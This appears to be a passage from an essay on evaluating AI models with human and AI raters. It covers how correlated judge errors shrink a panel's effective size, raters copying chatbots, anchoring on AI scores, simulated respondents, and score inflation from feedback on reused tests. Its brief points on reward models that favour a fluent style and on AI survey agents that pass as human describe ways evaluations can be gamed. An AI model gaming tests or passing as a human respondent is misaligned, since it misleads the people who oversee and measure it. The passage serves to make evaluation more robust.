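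Several groups have estimated how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. If a hundred human raters each copied a chatbot from a different company, and those chatbots' errors correlated at 0.34, the panel would be equivalent to about three independent raters.

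Only some raters will copy a chatbot, so the next table covers a panel of 100 in which some raters copy the same chatbot and the rest are independent. It assumes the chatbot's errors are as large as a person's.

| Raters who copy | The panel counts as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 8 | 64 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 84 | 1.4 |

The rows roughly match the rates reported by Sehgal and colleagues across Prolific, Xu and Malkin on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues for summaries, and Xu and Malkin on MTurk. A real panel would do somewhat better, since workers use different chatbots and edit the output. But the loss grows much faster than the number of copiers. Thirty copiers weaken a panel of 100 far more than losing thirty raters would, which would still leave 70.

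### Suggestions, tastes and simulated people

Some rating tasks show raters an AI's score first and ask them to correct it. Suppose each rater averages the AI's score with the one she would have given alone, and that the errors in all these scores are independent with variance 1. Each rater's error variance then falls from 1 to 0.5, so tests of individual raters will show an improvement. But every rater's answer now contains half of the AI's error, which gives the raters' errors a correlation of 0.5. The average of a hundred raters therefore has an error variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 if they had not seen the AI's score.

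Half is only an illustration, because how far real raters move towards a suggestion will depend on the task. The Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues gives some evidence for the overall pattern. Summaries that looked AI-written kept more of the abstract's key terms (40% against 31%) but were much more alike. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that data like these can look human even when a model has shaped the thinking behind them.

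People might also come to share a model's taste without consulting it. Xu and Malkin cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to use words that language models use especially often, such as "delve". This is evidence of a change in how people talk, but it doesn't establish that they now prefer answers written that way. A developer could check whether preferences are changing by having new raters judge the same set of old answer pairs every year.

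Whether such a shift matters depends on what a developer wants to measure. If she wants to know what people like, and their taste has changed, the new ratings are correct. But if she wants to know whether answers are true, raters who have learned to trust a fluent, orderly style will make the same mistake as a reward model that favours it.

Finally, a model may predict people's answers so well that asking them seems pointless. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study in which language models reproduced participants' survey answers about as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. Even more accurate predictions may be possible, because a person's second answer is a noisy guide to her first.

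If the two answers correlate at 0.64 because each is a stable opinion plus independent noise, a model that predicted the stable opinion perfectly would correlate with the first answer at 0.80. A model that only matches the retest correlation of 0.64 accounts for 64% of the variation in stable opinions, so people's answers can still add information about the other 36%.

Simulated respondents can also give less varied answers than real people, according to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, which concludes that simulated respondents can't replace human samples for estimating how common something is. The main limitation is that a predictor learns from past answers. If an update has a fault that raters haven't met before, as GPT-4o's did, past ratings may not help predict how people will react to it.

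### Working conditions and what they cost

Independence therefore has to come from how the evaluator recruits raters and sets their task. She first needs real people. Identity checks make it harder to run many fake accounts, and Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent this. But identity checks don't show who wrote an answer, since the workers in the ChatGPT records were all real. Having raters work in a supervised room solves that problem, but makes the group smaller and more local. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends the cheaper option of running a preliminary study online and inviting back only those who gave good answers. The evaluator then has to pay for an extra study and rely on a small group of regular raters, whose tastes developers may learn.

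Raters should commit to an answer before they talk to each other or see an AI's opinion, because either would raise r. On difficult material, this makes individual verdicts less accurate, because unaided people miss things. An evaluator can record one answer before raters get help and another after. This takes more of the raters' time, but it gives her both an independent verdict and a better-informed one, and shows how much the help changed the raters' answers.

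She should choose the questions after training ends, so that nobody could have trained for them, and make some of them open-ended. Rilla and colleagues' agents also looked least human in their open-ended answers. But people have to read these answers, and they may interpret them differently. When two of Xu and Malkin's researchers sorted the answers to one open-ended question by theme, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they had to resolve their disagreements by discussion. The release also has to wait until this work is done.

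Raters from varied backgrounds are worth recruiting, even if they are individually less reliable. Twenty similar raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent raters. Twenty varied raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about 6.9, or about 3.4 if each has twice the error variance of a similar rater. The evaluator has to recruit more widely, perhaps translate the task, and decide how to interpret disagreement. People from different backgrounds may want different things from an answer, and this calculation would treat those differences as error.

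The last condition is about how much feedback the developer receives. If he gets a verdict on each of 500 items, he learns up to 500 bits, and under the information bound for reused tests, his next score on those items could be inflated by up to 59 points on average. If he gets only a single "pass" or "fail" for the whole set, the limit is 2.6 points. But then he can't see which answers were bad, so he can't fix them or dispute a rater's mistake. The evaluator could release the individual verdicts after retiring the items, but she would have to write new items each time.

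### The case against surprise questions

Unpredictable questions make results harder to compare. If one model is tested on this spring's questions and its successor on the autumn's, a difference in their scores may come from the questions. The evaluator can test both models on the new questions if the old model is still available, but this doubles the number of ratings needed. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, either, because people can anticipate the questions once they have been used.

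Both sides of the argument about survey agents have complained that the other's work is hard to audit. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood withheld his agent's code, so nobody can verify what it did. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the Prolific study, because the company doesn't let outside researchers test its detector. Each side had a reason for secrecy. Zhang and colleagues published their materials, so outsiders can check their work, but the next person to build an agent can also practise on the same tests.

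An evaluator who writes questions after seeing a model can target its weak points or avoid them. She could limit this by fixing the method for choosing questions in advance, giving an outsider a sealed copy of the questions before the raters start, and publishing them afterwards. Others could then check what she did, and the developer would not see the questions early. Writing new questions this way is too slow and expensive for a team that compares versions every day. Such a team will need a fixed test for routine work and can save new questions for deciding whether to release a model.
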